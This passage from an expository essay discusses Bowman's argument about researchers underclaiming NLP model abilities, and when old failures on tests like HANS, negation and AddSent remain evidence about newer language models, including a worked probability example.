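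The second part of Bowman's rule has two weaknesses. "Less capable than the best current systems" soon becomes outdated unless the writer gives a date. General ability is also an unreliable guide to whether a particular failure persists. RoBERTa was far more accurate than the early systems on ordinary inference items but lost about as large a share of its accuracy as they did when an irrelevant negation followed the hypothesis. It would help to add a fourth item stating whether anyone has repeated the test on a newer model, and with what result.

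### Why underclaiming might do harm

A field that misjudges its systems can waste effort on problems it has already solved. Bowman was more concerned about researchers' credibility. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort job applications, and the model is biased against some applicants. Researchers might try to discourage the company by saying that the model doesn't understand language. But if the model does what the company needs, the company may stop trusting these researchers and ignore their accurate warning about bias too.

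Bowman made a similar argument about the future. Better language systems could disrupt education, medicine and law, and make surveillance and misinformation more effective. Some researchers also expect highly capable AI to threaten human civilisation. Bowman found none of the arguments for this conclusive, but thought that both sides needed an accurate account of what current systems can do. People who underestimate these systems will start preparing too late if the danger is real, and researchers will need credible evidence to correct the belief in it if it isn't. He gave no data showing that underclaiming had reduced researchers' influence or delayed any preparation, so his case for these harms rests on their plausibility.

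Potts raised an objection from his own experience. People outside the field sometimes want to use a model for something it was never meant to do, such as using a model trained on film reviews to make predictions about job applicants. Telling them that the technology doesn't work might be an exaggeration, but it could prevent real harm. Bowman replied that his paper was about how researchers talk to one another, and that in a case like this researchers could point to specific evidence of what would go wrong and wouldn't need to exaggerate.

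### Was there "no reason to expect" similar failures?

Reruns published in 2020 found the same kind of failure in BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa as in the systems of 2017, smaller but still substantial. Bowman later wrote that there was "no reason to expect" the failures of 2017 to resemble those of current systems in either size or kind. He was right that the 2017 results alone couldn't show a resemblance, but the reruns were already available as evidence, and his own figures for BERT and XLNet came from one of them.

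Bowman presumably used "current systems" to mean the best models of 2021, such as DeBERTa, but he said he knew of no results for newer models on this test. His newest comparison was therefore with a model from 2019, an example of the lag he was criticising. Still, losses had shrunk from the early systems to BERT and again to XLNet, so the natural guess was that newer models would make the same kind of error less often. The later results of Gupta and colleagues fit this guess.

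Gupta and colleagues agreed with Bowman that too many studies still relied on BERT-base, but they argued that the old tests were still relevant to stronger models. They asked why researchers should stop caring about problems that had mattered to them before. Many of the tests were still difficult, and the best scores on two of the three parts of HANS were only about 70%. Other failures had disappeared. On Breaking NLI, a 2018 test of simple word knowledge, the best model scored 97.9%, higher than on ordinary items.

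### When an old failure is good evidence

An old failure is evidence about a new system to the extent that whatever caused it is still there. If $k$ stands for each possible cause, and only one of them produced the failure, the chance that it carries over is

$$P(\text{carries over}) = \sum_k P(k) \times P(k \text{ still operates in the new system})$$

Suppose an early system fails an inference test. We think there is a 70% chance that the cause lies in its training dataset and a 30% chance that it lies in the network's design. BERT has a different design but learns the task from the same dataset. If a cause in the data has a 90% chance of affecting BERT and a cause in the design has a 10% chance, the failure carries over with probability

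$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

The old dataset matters much less for a general-purpose model that answers from a prompt. If the first chance is 30% instead of 90%, the result is 0.24. These invented numbers illustrate why the same failure can be good evidence about one new system and poor evidence about another.

If training data caused a failure, we have good reason to expect the same failure in a new system trained on that data. Gupta and colleagues supported this by training an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, an inference dataset they considered better than the older ones. The model's accuracy didn't drop notably on any part of HANS, so the weakness on HANS is evidently a result of the training data rather than a fixed property of transformers. The model's ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%, however. The finding also limits what we can infer about the models of 2025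 and 2026, because people mostly use them without fine-tuning them on SQuAD or MultiNLI.

Knowing why an old system failed helps predict which new systems will still fail, even when the data change. For example, someone who knew that the word vectors of early systems barely distinguished opposites could have correctly predicted that BERT would do better with antonyms. But researchers often proposed such causes after seeing how the transformers performed, which is easier than predicting the results.

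When nobody knows what causes a failure, it helps to know whether it has persisted across several generations of models. If it survives changes in network design, pretraining and size, none of these is likely to be the whole explanation. For example, researchers have found trouble with negation in models from BERT to GPT-5, although most of the tests differed, so this may not be one continuous failure. If each generation makes fewer errors, the latest result is a better starting point for a forecast than the first.

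A failure found in only one type of network is much weaker evidence that a new system will share it. Padded premises, for example, hurt early inference systems but barely affected transformers. An attack tuned to one trained model, such as AddAny, is even weaker evidence, because its strings often didn't work even on other early systems.

How far we can extrapolate a failure also depends on how we describe it. Iacono suggests that scores and rankings can become outdated after a single major release, while a pattern of errors may persist even when the score changes. We can infer almost nothing from BiDAF's F1 of 34 on AddSent about the score of a model released in 2026. The finding that systems trained on SQuAD favor sentences that resemble the question has held up much longer. For claims about error patterns, Iacono recommends retesting a few representative failures and stating which mechanism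 should still apply. Nobody has yet tested whether this distinction predicts how long a finding will hold.

### When researchers assume a failure has gone

The opposite mistake is to assume, without testing, that a newer model has overcome an old failure. The asymmetry Bowman described makes this mistake easy too. If researchers rarely retest failures, a lack of reports of a failure in new models is poor evidence that it is gone. A higher score on ordinary items doesn't prove it is gone either, as Flan-T5's results on the yes/no contrast sets showed.

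Gringras and Salahshoor give the same caveat about their audit: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They measured how old or weak the tested models were but didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many negative results a better model would have reversed.

Even a new test can mislead if it uses only one format. In 2022, Potts and Bowman disagreed publicly about whether language models could reason about negation. Bowman had given the models short, natural stories to continue, and the models did well. Potts had asked them explicit questions about what follows from what, and they did badly. The two concluded that each had been right about the kind of prompt they had used. Someone who saw only Potts's results would have missed the models' ability to handle negation in stories, while someone who saw only Bowman's might have trusted such a model to work out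 the consequences of a legal contract, which Potts thought it could not do.

A law firm about to let a model read contracts takes a greater risk by wrongly assuming that the old trouble with negation has gone than by wrongly assuming that it remains. The reverse is true for someone planning for the effects of more capable systems.
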